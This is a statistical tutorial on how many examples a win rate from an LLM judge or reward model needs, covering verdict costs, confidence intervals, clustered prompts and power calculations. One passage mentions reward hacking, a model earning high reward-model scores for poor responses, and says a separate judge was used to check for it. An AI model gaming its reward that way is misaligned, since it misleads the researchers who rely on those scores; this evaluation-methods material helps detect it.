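# Small samples with a costly AI judge: how many examples a win rate needs

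## Why judge 128 examples with one model and 1,000 with another?

A win rate is the share of examples on which a judge prefers one language model's response to another's. Researchers report it for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising a post, giving advice or holding a conversation. The judge can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so many published win rates come from another model. Some researchers pay a strong commercial model for each verdict. Others run a small scoring model on their own hardware, where an extra verdict costs almost nothing. The choice of judge tends to settle the sample size as well: perhaps 128 examples when every verdict appears on a bill, and 1,000 when none does. (The pair 128 and 1,000 is an illustration and comes from no particular paper.)

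### From prompts to a percentage

To get a win rate, a researcher samples a set of prompts and has the model under test generate a response to each. Each response goes up against a reference response: a fixed response to the same prompt, from a baseline model or a person. The judge returns a verdict on each pair, and the researcher averages the verdicts, usually counting a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of examples

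With 60 wins, 20 ties and 48 losses on 128 examples, the win rate is 70/128, or 54.7%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, took human-written summaries as the reference responses, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. Their own training method, DPO, reached a win rate of about 61%, and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, reached 57%. Both methods were compared with the human summaries rather than with each other. A fixed reference is convenient because any number of models can be compared with it. Researchers can also compare two models directly, as Rafailov and colleagues did in a separate test with human judges, who preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58% of the time.

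*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a "win-tie rate", which counts each tie as a full win instead of half. On the 128 examples above, the win-tie rate would be 80/128, or 62.5%, nearly eight points higher than the win rate. Two equally good models with 54 wins each and 20 ties would both score 57.8%. A win-tie rate of 66% is therefore weaker evidence than a win rate of 66%, and how much weaker depends on the number of ties.

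The two kinds of judge work differently. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted with the user's request, both responses and an instruction to pick the better one. It generates text, often a short explanation followed by "A", "B" or "tie", and each token (a word or piece of a word) requires a new pass through the network.

A reward model writes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual construction: take a language model, add a linear layer on top that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses where people have marked the one they prefer. Training typically assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

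P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. For a win rate, the response with the higher score wins, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 3. Scoring a response takes one forward pass (one run of the text through the network). The reference responses need scoring only once, however many models are compared with them.

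### What a verdict costs

Commercial providers charge by the token, and in the illustrative prices used here they charge more for output (what the judge writes) than for input (what the researcher sends). Suppose the instructions, the prompt and both responses come to 1,500 tokens, the judge writes 300, and the prices are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. One verdict then costs

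1,500 × $4/1,000,000 + 300 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.006 + $0.006 = $0.012

A single comparison costs $12 on 1,000 examples and $1.54 on 128. For anyone with a research budget, saving about $10 wouldn't justify cutting the sample by seven-eighths if they were running only one comparison.

The cost adds up over many comparisons. A researcher following a training run may want a win rate for each of 50 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Many LLM judges also favour a response because it comes first, or because it comes second, so a careful researcher runs each comparison in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges for consistency and bias. Judging 50 checkpoints on 1,000 examples in both orders takes 100,000 calls and costs $1,200. With 128 examples, it takes 12,800 calls and costs about $154.

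Norman and colleagues also list April 2026 input prices for their 21 judges, ranging from $0.15 per million tokens for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B to $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. They leave out output prices, reasoning that verdicts are short. That is fair for a judge that answers with one letter, but in the example above output makes up half the cost. The table therefore assumes that the output price is five times the input price, the same ratio as before. Its last two rows are for a reasoning judge, which writes out its working before its verdict, here 3,000 tokens in all.

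| Judge and prices per million tokens | One verdict | 1,000 examples, one order | 50 checkpoints × 128 examples, both orders | 50 checkpoints × 1,000 examples, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 input, $20 output, 300 tokens written | $0.012 | $12 | $154 | $1,200 |
| $5 input (listed), $25 output (assumed), 300 tokens written | $0.015 | $15 | $192 | $1,500 |
| $0.15 input (listed), $0.75 output (assumed), 300 tokens written | $0.00045 | $0.45 | $6 | $45 |
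| $4 input, $20 output, 3,000 tokens written | $0.066 | $66 | $845 | $6,600 |
| $5 input (listed), $25 output (assumed), 3,000 tokens written | $0.083 | $83 | $1,056 | $8,250 |

Actual costs fall in this range. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four commercial judges repeat their verdicts ten times on three standard sets of prompts. The completed runs produced roughly 500,000 verdicts, and the whole project cost on the order of $5,000, or about a cent per verdict. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, paid more, about $0.04 per GPT-4 query and $300 for one experiment on 300 poems, with each pair judged in both orders. They state that the cost limited the size and number of their experiments.

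At the $45 in the third row, though, money is no reason to stop at 128 examples, even for 50 checkpoints. The case for a small sample therefore depends on wanting an expensive judge, and whether one is worth the money varies with the task. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 95.6% of the time and GPT-oss 120B 85.4%. On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, the two were almost level, at 84.8% and 83.3%.

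Papadatos and Freedman also considered cheaper judges but stayed with GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo cost a third as much as GPT-4 but changed its verdict more often when they swapped the order of the responses. A small sentiment classifier scored "It's good, however it has flaws" as slightly more positive than "It's good".

### Request limits and waiting

Providers cap how many requests an account may send, and at large volumes the cap can matter more than the price. The quota on Ayyagari's project allowed about two to three requests a second for the Claude judges, and each judge took roughly 18 hours. A full set of runs for one judge comes to 146,500 verdicts, or 2.3 a second over 18 hours, so the quota accounts for nearly all of that time.

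At 2.5 requests a second, the 100,000 calls in the checkpoint example take 11 hours and the 12,800 calls take 85 minutes. Judging a single checkpoint in both orders takes 13 minutes with 1,000 examples and under two with 128. That difference is tolerable in a final evaluation, but more of a nuisance when someone wants the win rate to decide whether to continue a training run. The rate limit is a softer constraint than the price, since Ayyagari notes that the provider can raise the quota on request.

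A local reward model has no usage quota or per-call fees. It scores each response separately, so there are no pairs to judge again in reverse order. For 50 checkpoints and 1,000 prompts, it makes 50,000 passes over the new responses and 1,000 over the references. At an assumed 20 responses a second, this takes about 43 minutes on hardware the researcher already has. The researcher must still generate 1,000 responses from every checkpoint, which may well take more computing than the scoring if the responses are long.

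### Sample sizes in published work

Published samples vary in size. Ayyagari's study uses three standard benchmarks, MT-Bench (80 prompts), Arena-Hard (500) and AlpacaEval 2 (805). Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 each supply an older version of GPT-4 as a fixed reference model, so they yield win rates directly. On MT-Bench, whose prompts have two turns, Ayyagari's judges scored each response from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two responses. Papadatos and Freedman used 300 poems for their main result and 100 or 200 for side experiments.

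Wang and colleagues used both kinds of judge in one paper. A public reward model supplied the average scores in their main results. They then drew 300 test prompts at random and had GPT-4 compare their method with each rival, partly to check for reward hacking, where a model earns high scores for poor responses. They report 18 such comparisons, which required 5,400 verdicts instead of the 18,000 that 1,000 prompts each would have required. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly used reward models to guide the training of their language models and GPT-5 to judge the results head-to-head. This division seems sensible because a reward model's scores are poor evidence that training with it worked, and a costly judge at least provides evidence from a different source.

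A sample of 128 is larger than MT-Bench's and smaller than most of the others here. Programmers often choose powers of two like 128 because they split evenly into batches of 16, 32 or 64. The number appears elsewhere for similar reasons, as when Rafailov and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses per prompt in one of their baselines, a separate quantity from the number of examples judged. A sample of 120 or 140 would give a win rate about as precise, and at any of these sizes chance alone can move the win rate by several points.

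### What the win rate is supposed to estimate

Whether 128 examples are enough depends on what the researcher wants to know, and papers often leave this unsaid. There are three plausible targets.

One is human preference, the share of prompts on which people would prefer the model's response to the reference. This is usually the quantity that matters, and an LLM judge is only a substitute for it. Rafailov and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a substitute by comparing summaries from several methods with summaries from PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time with a prompt that mentioned conciseness and 47% with a simpler prompt, so changing the wording was enough to turn a narrow win into a narrow loss. For a model with only basic fine-tuning, the win rate was 43% with human judges and 32% or 27% with GPT-4, depending on the prompt.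 Chance accounts for part of these gaps, since the human study was small. But where a judge's preferences do differ from people's, collecting more of its verdicts only gives a more precise measure of the judge's preferences.

Another possible target is the costly judge's own preference over all prompts of the same kind, including unsampled ones. This is the target for a researcher who uses GPT-4 or Claude as the standard and wants to know how a model would do on next month's requests. Both the 128 prompts and AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are then samples from a very large population.

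The last is the costly judge's preference on one fixed benchmark. If we only want a model's score on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, judging all 805 is a complete count, and the only chance variation left in the judging is that the judge may give different verdicts on the same comparison. Judging only 128 also leaves sampling error, because the win rate on the other 677 might be different.

Ayyagari's results show how much the last two targets can differ. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, ten repeat runs over the same 500 Arena-Hard prompts produced the same top model, top three and top five every time, so the result is very stable for that fixed benchmark. Ayyagari then resampled the prompts to imitate drawing a new benchmark of the same kind, and could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in the ten-model ranking. The second result is the relevant one for generalising beyond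 those 500 prompts. Neither result applies to human preference, because the study did not measure agreement with people.

The reward model's 1,000 verdicts estimate its own preference, not any of the three directly. They are useful to the extent that this preference agrees with the target, and a larger sample cannot guarantee that agreement.

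## How far can a win rate from 128 examples move by chance?

Suppose two models are equally good, so that the judge would prefer each of them half the time over all possible prompts. A researcher who samples 128 prompts will see exactly 64 wins for each model only about once in 14 attempts. In about 95% of samples, a model will win between 53 and 75 times, so its win rate will vary by chance from 41% to 59%. With 1,000 prompts, the range is 469 to 531 wins, or 47% to 53%.

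### The standard error

To see where these ranges come from, take verdicts that are either wins or losses, and score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the true win rate is p, the average score is p. A win lies 1 − p above that average and a loss lies p below it, so the variance of one verdict (its average squared distance from the mean) is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Two verdicts are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other, and the variances of independent verdicts add up. The number of wins in n verdicts therefore has variance np(1 − p). Turning that count into a win rate means dividing by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

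standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a true win rate of 50%, the standard error is 4.4 points for 128 examples and 1.6 points for 1,000. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% margins are therefore 8.7 points for 128 examples and 3.1 points for 1,000.

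| Examples | Standard error at 50% (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | ±24.5 |
| 128 | 4.4 | ±8.7 |
| 300 | 2.9 | ±5.7 |
| 512 | 2.2 | ±4.3 |
| 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 9,604 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

The margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Going from 128 examples to 1,000 makes the sample 7.8 times larger but the margin only 2.8 times smaller. If the two models are equally good, the number of wins typically differs from half the sample by about 5.7 with 128 examples and by about 15.8 with 1,000. This difference grows more slowly than the sample because lucky and unlucky verdicts partly cancel, so it falls from 4.4% of the sample to 1.6%.

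The standard error depends much less on the true win rate than on the sample size. For 128 examples, it is 4.3 points at a true rate of 60%, 3.5 at 80% and 2.7 at 90%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error beside every evaluation score. Its formulas treat the prompts as random draws from a much larger population, so they suit a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about future prompts as well as the sampled ones. They also account for randomness in the model's response and the judge's verdict, since both affect whether a prompt counts as a win, but they don't account for judge bias.

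### Two intervals for 77 wins in 128

In practice the researcher doesn't know p and has to work from the observed win rate. The usual confidence interval puts the observed rate into the standard error formula. For 77 wins in 128, the win rate is 60.2% and the standard error is 4.3 points, so the normal interval is

60.2% ± 1.96 × 4.3 points = 51.7% to 68.6%

The model probably beats the reference, but the data fit a narrow lead about as well as a two-to-one one.

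The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation without assuming that the observed rate gives the right standard error. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the one that p itself implies:

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With r for the observed rate and z for 1.96, they are

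(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 77 wins in 128, this interval runs from 51.5% to 68.2%. Its centre is slightly closer to 50%, but neither end has moved by more than half a percentage point, so both intervals support the same conclusion.

### Eight categories of 16

The choice of interval matters more when a researcher splits the sample into smaller groups. Suppose the 128 prompts fall into eight categories of 16, such as coding, advice and summaries, and the model wins 15 of the 16 coding prompts. The observed win rate is 93.8%. The normal interval runs from 81.9% to 105.6%, though a win rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 71.7% to 98.9%.

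The lower ends of the intervals differ by ten points, which is the more serious problem. If the true rate were 75%, the standard error with 16 examples would be 10.8 points, so 15 wins would be only 1.7 standard errors above expectation, which is unusual but quite possible. The normal interval excludes 75% because it uses the standard error at 93.8%, which is 6.1 points.

With 16 wins out of 16, the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found intervals with zero width and intervals that extended past 0% or 100% on real benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem.) They also show that an interval extends past 0% or 100% when the share of wins or of losses is above zero but below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). Its upper end first passes 100% at 13 wins in a category of 16, and at 125 wins in the full sample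 of 128.

A breakdown by category isn't very informative, even when the interval for a single category is sound. If the true win rate were 60% in all eight categories, with 16 prompts each, the best and worst would still typically differ by about 35 points. A gap between 75% on coding and 44% on advice may therefore be due entirely to chance.

### The Bayesian alternative

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each true rate is before any data arrive. They use a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After the verdicts come in, the updated distribution is

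Beta(1 + wins, 1 + losses)

The beta distribution is a standard family of curves from 0 to 1, and most statistics software can compute its percentiles. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th.

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 602 wins in 1,000 | 57.2% to 63.2% | 57.1% to 63.2% | 57.1% to 63.2% |
| 77 wins in 128 | 51.7% to 68.6% | 51.5% to 68.2% | 51.5% to 68.2% |
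| 15 wins in 16 | 81.9% to 105.6% | 71.7% to 98.9% | 71.3% to 98.5% |
| 16 wins in 16 | 100% to 100% | 80.6% to 100% | 80.5% to 99.9% |

Given the prior and the data, the true win rate has a 95% chance of lying inside a 95% Bayesian interval. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. The posterior distribution also gives the probability that the true win rate exceeds 50%, which is about 99% for 77 wins in 128 examples.

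The drawback of a Bayesian interval is that it requires a prior. A uniform prior makes a 3% win rate as plausible as 50%, which is odd if the researcher is comparing neighbouring checkpoints from one training run. Bowyer and colleagues chose it so that the data, rather than their own expectations, would determine the interval. With 128 examples the choice hardly matters, because the uniform prior has about the same effect as adding one win and one loss.

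### How often the normal interval misses

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 datasets in all. They knew the true rate behind every dataset, so they could count how often each kind of interval contained it.

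At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. The bootstrap interval, which is built by resampling the observed data thousands of times, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%.

The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, including rates like 2% and 97%, where the normal approximation is at its worst. It therefore overstates the problem for a win rate near 50%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage for individual rates. With 100 examples, coverage was generally below 95% except quite near a true rate of 50%. It also changed sharply between nearby rates, from 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% to 91.1% at 10.7%. These jumps occur because the number of wins is a whole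 number, so a tiny change in the true rate can move that rate outside the interval for one possible number of wins.

With 128 independent verdicts and a true rate of 50%, the same calculation gives coverage of 93.7% for the normal interval and 95.8% for the Wilson interval. The difference comes only from samples with exactly 53 or 75 wins. At 75 wins, the normal interval starts at 50.06% and excludes the true rate, while the Wilson interval starts at 49.93% and includes it. These lower limits are too close to justify opposite conclusions.

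So the warning against normal intervals below a few hundred examples matters little in practice for an overall win rate near 50% on 128 unrelated prompts. It matters much more for small categories and for lopsided results, such as a strong model winning 97% of the time against a weak reference. Bowyer and colleagues themselves say that no fixed sample size separates safe from unsafe uses of normal intervals. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use anything else.

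Brown and colleagues suggest an even simpler method for samples above 40, which is to add two wins and two losses and then use the normal formula. For 77 wins in 128, this gives 51.5% to 68.2%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place. The method doesn't suit the categories of 16, where 15 wins would again produce an interval that passes 100%.

### Ties make the win rate steadier

The formula p(1 − p)/n assumes that every verdict is a win or a loss. A tie counts as half a win, which is closer to the average than either, so ties reduce the variance. If t is the share of ties and p is the win rate with ties counted as half, the variance of one verdict is

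p(1 − p) − t/4

In the earlier example of 60 wins, 20 ties and 48 losses, the win rate is 54.7% and the share of ties is 15.6%. The standard error comes to 4.0 points, where the win-or-lose formula gives 4.4. As Miller points out, the win-or-lose formula tends to make intervals too wide when scores can be fractions. He recommends the general formula, which estimates the variance from the scores themselves and works with or without ties:

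standard error = √(sum of (score − average score)² / (n(n − 1)))

Ties pull the win rate towards 50% and shrink the standard error in the same proportion, so the smaller standard error doesn't mean stronger evidence. If the researcher drops the 20 ties, the win rate becomes 60/108, or 55.6%, with a standard error of 4.8 points. The lead over 50% and the standard error both grow by about a fifth, so the lead is still about 1.2 standard errors.

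The Wilson formula and the beta distribution both assume two outcomes. For three outcomes (win, tie and loss), a researcher can adapt a method that Bowyer and colleagues use for another metric, replacing the beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes it to more than two outcomes. Drawing many sets of win, tie and loss rates from Dirichlet(61, 21, 49) and computing wins plus half of ties for each gives an interval of about 47% to 62%. Reward models rarely need this because their scores have many decimal places, so two are almost never equal. The win-tie rate doesn't need it either, because each verdict counts as 0 or 1.

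### Related prompts make it less steady

Ties change the interval by a fraction of a point. Related prompts can widen it far more. Suppose the 128 prompts are eight questions about each of 16 documents. If the model handles one document badly, it may lose on most of its eight questions, so the verdicts aren't independent and their variances no longer simply add.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for pairs of prompts from the same group:

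clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (scoreᵢ − average)(scoreⱼ − average))

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over all pairs i and j from the same group, counting each pair in both orders. When both scores in a pair are above average, or both are below, the product is positive and increases the error. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

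Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same maths questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

For groups of equal size there is a shortcut that helps with planning. With m prompts in each group and a correlation of ρ between verdicts in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

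1 + (m − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, where many maths problems come from one template, and 0.037 for SWE-bench Verified, where software tasks come from 12 code repositories. The table applies those values and three others to 16 groups of eight prompts at a true win rate of 50%.

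| Correlation within a group | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Independent verdicts with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | ±8.7 | 128 |
| 0.037 (SWE-bench Verified) | 5.0 | ±9.7 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | ±11.3 | 75 |
| 0.74 (GSM-Symbolic) | 11.0 | ±21.5 | 21 |
| 1 | 12.5 | ±24.5 | 16 |

Qiu also measured the effect on samples of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so its coverage dropped from 99% to 51%.

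These studies scored answers as right or wrong. Win rates may cluster less, because a difficult document is difficult for the reference model too, so some of the shared difficulty should cancel. Verdicts would still cluster if a model were unusually good or bad at one kind of document. The only way to find out how much they cluster is to calculate the clustered error on the actual verdicts.

That calculation needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, a method closely related to the clustered standard error. Its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository. Taking ρ from earlier results and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect worked better, covering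 the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on the concentrated samples.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions. In small samples, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave intervals that reached their stated coverage. The ordinary and clustered normal intervals both fell short. The test favored the Bayesian model because the data were generated from that same model. It also assumed very strong clustering, since half of the simulated datasets would have a within-group correlation above about 0.59. The result is a good reason to be careful with a handful of groups, but it applies less to 128 weakly related prompts.

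Judging each pair of responses in both orders also produces grouped verdicts. With 128 prompts, there are 256 verdicts, and using n = 256 in the formula gives a standard error of 3.1 points. If the two orders usually agree, the true standard error is close to 4.4 points. Averaging the two verdicts for each prompt before doing any calculations avoids this underestimate.

### When the target is a fixed benchmark

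So far we have treated the prompts as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. If the researcher instead wants the score on a fixed benchmark of N prompts and judges a random n of them, those n results count directly toward the score, and the only uncertainty is about the N − n unjudged prompts.

The error in the estimate is the difference between the judged and unjudged win rates, multiplied by the unjudged share of the benchmark, (N − n)/N. With a variance of v per verdict, the difference between the two rates has variance v/n + v/(N − n). Multiplying this by the square of the unjudged share gives (v/n) × (1 − n/N), so the standard error becomes

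√(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

For 128 of 1,000 prompts, the second factor is 0.93 and the standard error falls from 4.4 points to 4.1, so judging an eighth of a benchmark is nearly as uncertain as judging 128 prompts from an unlimited supply. For 128 of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the standard error is 3.8 points. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, uses N − 1 in place of one N in the formula, which makes no visible difference at these sizes.

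Sampling a larger fraction of a test narrows the margin more. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) considers a subset of 5,000 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, or 35.6% of the total. For any model, it gives a 95% guarantee that the score on the subset is within 1.54 points of the full score. The formula above gives a margin of 1.1 points for a model scoring 50%, but it relies on the normal approximation.

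The finite-pool correction can matter even when nobody intends to estimate a fixed benchmark's score. Qiu first predicted the spread of GSM-Symbolic scores from the design effect alone, and expected scores from ten templates to have 2.77 times the standard deviation of scores from 100. On held-out questions, the ratio was 3.52. The prediction was too low because a sample of 100 templates used up much of the available pool, so its scores varied less than the formula implied. With the correction, the prediction was 3.49.

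The smaller error applies only to claims about the benchmark itself. According to *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026), a suitably constructed interval for the wider population is also valid for the fixed benchmark, though wider than necessary. An interval for the fixed benchmark can be far too narrow for the wider population. For example, a researcher who judges all 1,000 prompts has a correction factor of zero but still has a margin of about 3.1 points for new prompts of the same kind.

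Even for the benchmark itself, a small error remains if responses or verdicts vary between runs. Qiu's formula therefore shrinks only the variance from choosing prompts and leaves the noise between attempts unchanged.

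## How many examples does it take to tell two models apart?

A 95% margin describes how uncertain a win rate is once the verdicts are in. Deciding how many verdicts to buy requires thinking about the test's power, which is the probability that the comparison will show a difference if one model really is better. Power depends on how much better the model is, how many examples the judge sees and how strict the test is. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting that they will miss one real difference in five.

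### Testing a head-to-head win rate against 50%

When a judge compares model A directly with model B, two equally good models should each win half the time. The usual test calls a result significant if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The standard error here is the one for equally good models, 0.5/√n, so equal models produce a significant result about 5% of the time. For A to come out significantly ahead, its observed win rate must reach

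threshold = 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n

With 128 examples the threshold is 58.7%. Wins come in whole numbers, so in practice A needs 76 of them, or 59.4%.

If A's true win rate is p, its observed win rates scatter around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% power, four-fifths of them must land above the threshold. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so we need

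p − 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a true win rate of 60%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring the result gives 194 examples.

| True win rate | Examples for 80% power | Power with 128 examples | Power with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | 92% | over 99% |
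| 60% | 194 | 59% | over 99% |
| 55% | 783 | 18% | 89% |
| 53% | 2,180 | 9% | 49% |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6% | 25% |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and increases the number needed at a 55% win rate from 783 to about 1,050. These figures assume unrelated prompts and a sample size fixed in advance, since stopping as soon as a result looks significant changes the error rates. If the prompts are related, the number needed is multiplied by the design effect. For prompts in groups of eight with a correlation of 0.1, this raises 783 to about 1,330.

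A researcher with a fixed number of examples can solve the same equation for p. The answer is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test detects with 80% power. With 128 examples, it is a win rate of about 62.3%, or about five wins for every three losses. With 1,000, it is about 54.4%, or about six wins for every five losses.

A non-significant result on 128 examples is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. If A's true win rate is 55%, the test will miss the difference more than four times in five. Reporting the minimum detectable effect with the result makes this clear to readers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared ways of reducing bias in LLM judges by measuring how often each version agreed with human labels on the same 400 items, and reported a minimum detectable effect of 4 to 5 points. Two of the five judges improved by less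 than that, and Soumik describes their gains as non-significant and within the undetectable range.

### Two models against a common reference

Many papers instead judge A and B against the same reference responses and compare the two win rates, as Rafailov and colleagues did with DPO (61%) and PPO (57%). Both win rates are then uncertain, and the error in their difference depends on whether the two models tend to win on the same prompts.

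Let v_A and v_B be the variances of a single verdict for each model, and let r be the correlation between the two models' verdicts across prompts. The variance of the difference in win rates is

(v_A + v_B − 2r × √(v_A × v_B)) / n

When both win rates are near 50%, each variance is about ¼, and the standard error of the difference becomes

√(1/(2n)) × √(1 − r)

If the two models ran on separate sets of prompts, r would be zero. Running them on the same prompts multiplies the error in the difference between their win rates by √(1 − r), because an unusually easy or hard set shifts both win rates together, and the shared shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

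| Examples per model | Correlation r | Standard error of the difference (points) | 95% margin (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 6.3 | ±12.2 | 17.5 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 4.4 | ±8.7 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | ±3.1 | 4.4 |

To get this benefit, the researcher has to analyse the verdicts in pairs, by subtracting B's score from A's on each prompt and computing the standard error of those differences. r can't be calculated from two published win rates with separate error bars. A reader who has only those has to assume r = 0, which usually overstates the uncertainty.

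McNemar's test is the standard paired test for verdicts that are only wins or losses. It ignores every prompt on which both models beat the reference or both lose to it, and tests whether the remaining prompts split evenly between the two models. With both win rates near 50% and r = 0.5, the models get different verdicts on a quarter of the prompts, so a comparison on 128 examples uses only about 32 of them.

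Miller derives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons of this kind. In his worked example, he calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming fractional scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between models. He seems to have made an arithmetic error. He puts the variance of the paired difference at 1/9, but under his assumptions it is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which lowers the answer to 727. Win-or-lose verdicts have three times the variance of those fractional scores, so a win rate would need about 2,180 prompts, which matches the head-to-head requirement for a true win rate of 53%.

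Both designs need 783 prompts at r = 0.5 because the gap to detect and the standard error are the same in each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats the reference 55% of the time and B beats it 50% of the time, then A also beats B 55% of the time. So near 50%, a five-point gap against the reference corresponds to a head-to-head win rate five points above 50%. But the common reference costs twice as much, because it takes two verdicts per prompt, one for each model. At r = 0, it needs twice as many prompts as the head-to-head design and four times as many verdicts.

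If the true win rates of DPO and PPO were 61% and 57%, detecting the difference would take about 1,180 prompts at r = 0.5 and 2,370 at r = 0. When the two were compared directly, DPO won 58% of the time, and distinguishing that rate from 50% would take about 300 prompts. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4 judged the first and people judged the second.

Comparing each model with one reference, instead of with every other model, saves more verdicts as the number of models grows. For 50 checkpoints, using a reference takes 50 sets of verdicts, whereas comparing every pair takes 1,225.

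### How strongly verdicts correlate

Comparing both models with the same reference creates some correlation between their verdicts. Suppose that on each prompt the three responses (A's, B's and the reference) are equally likely to finish in any order. Both models beat the reference when it comes last, which happens a third of the time. Each model wins half the time, so if the verdicts were independent, both would win only a quarter of the time. The difference corresponds to a correlation of r = 1/3, before allowing for any similarity between A and B.

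r should be higher for similar models. Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. For models with similar scores, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, which implies an r of about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models must be about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and about 8 points in a paired one.

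Wang tested only correctness scores and says the findings may not apply to other evaluations. An r of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for planning a comparison of win rates, but the researcher should calculate r from the actual verdicts. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run may well correlate more strongly, since they often write similar responses.

Wang also explains why one error bar per model isn't enough for every comparison. If two models resemble each other but not the baseline, each one's difference from the baseline may be noisy while the difference between the two is quite stable. Error bars on their win rates against the baseline don't show that stability.

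### A reference at the wrong level wastes verdicts

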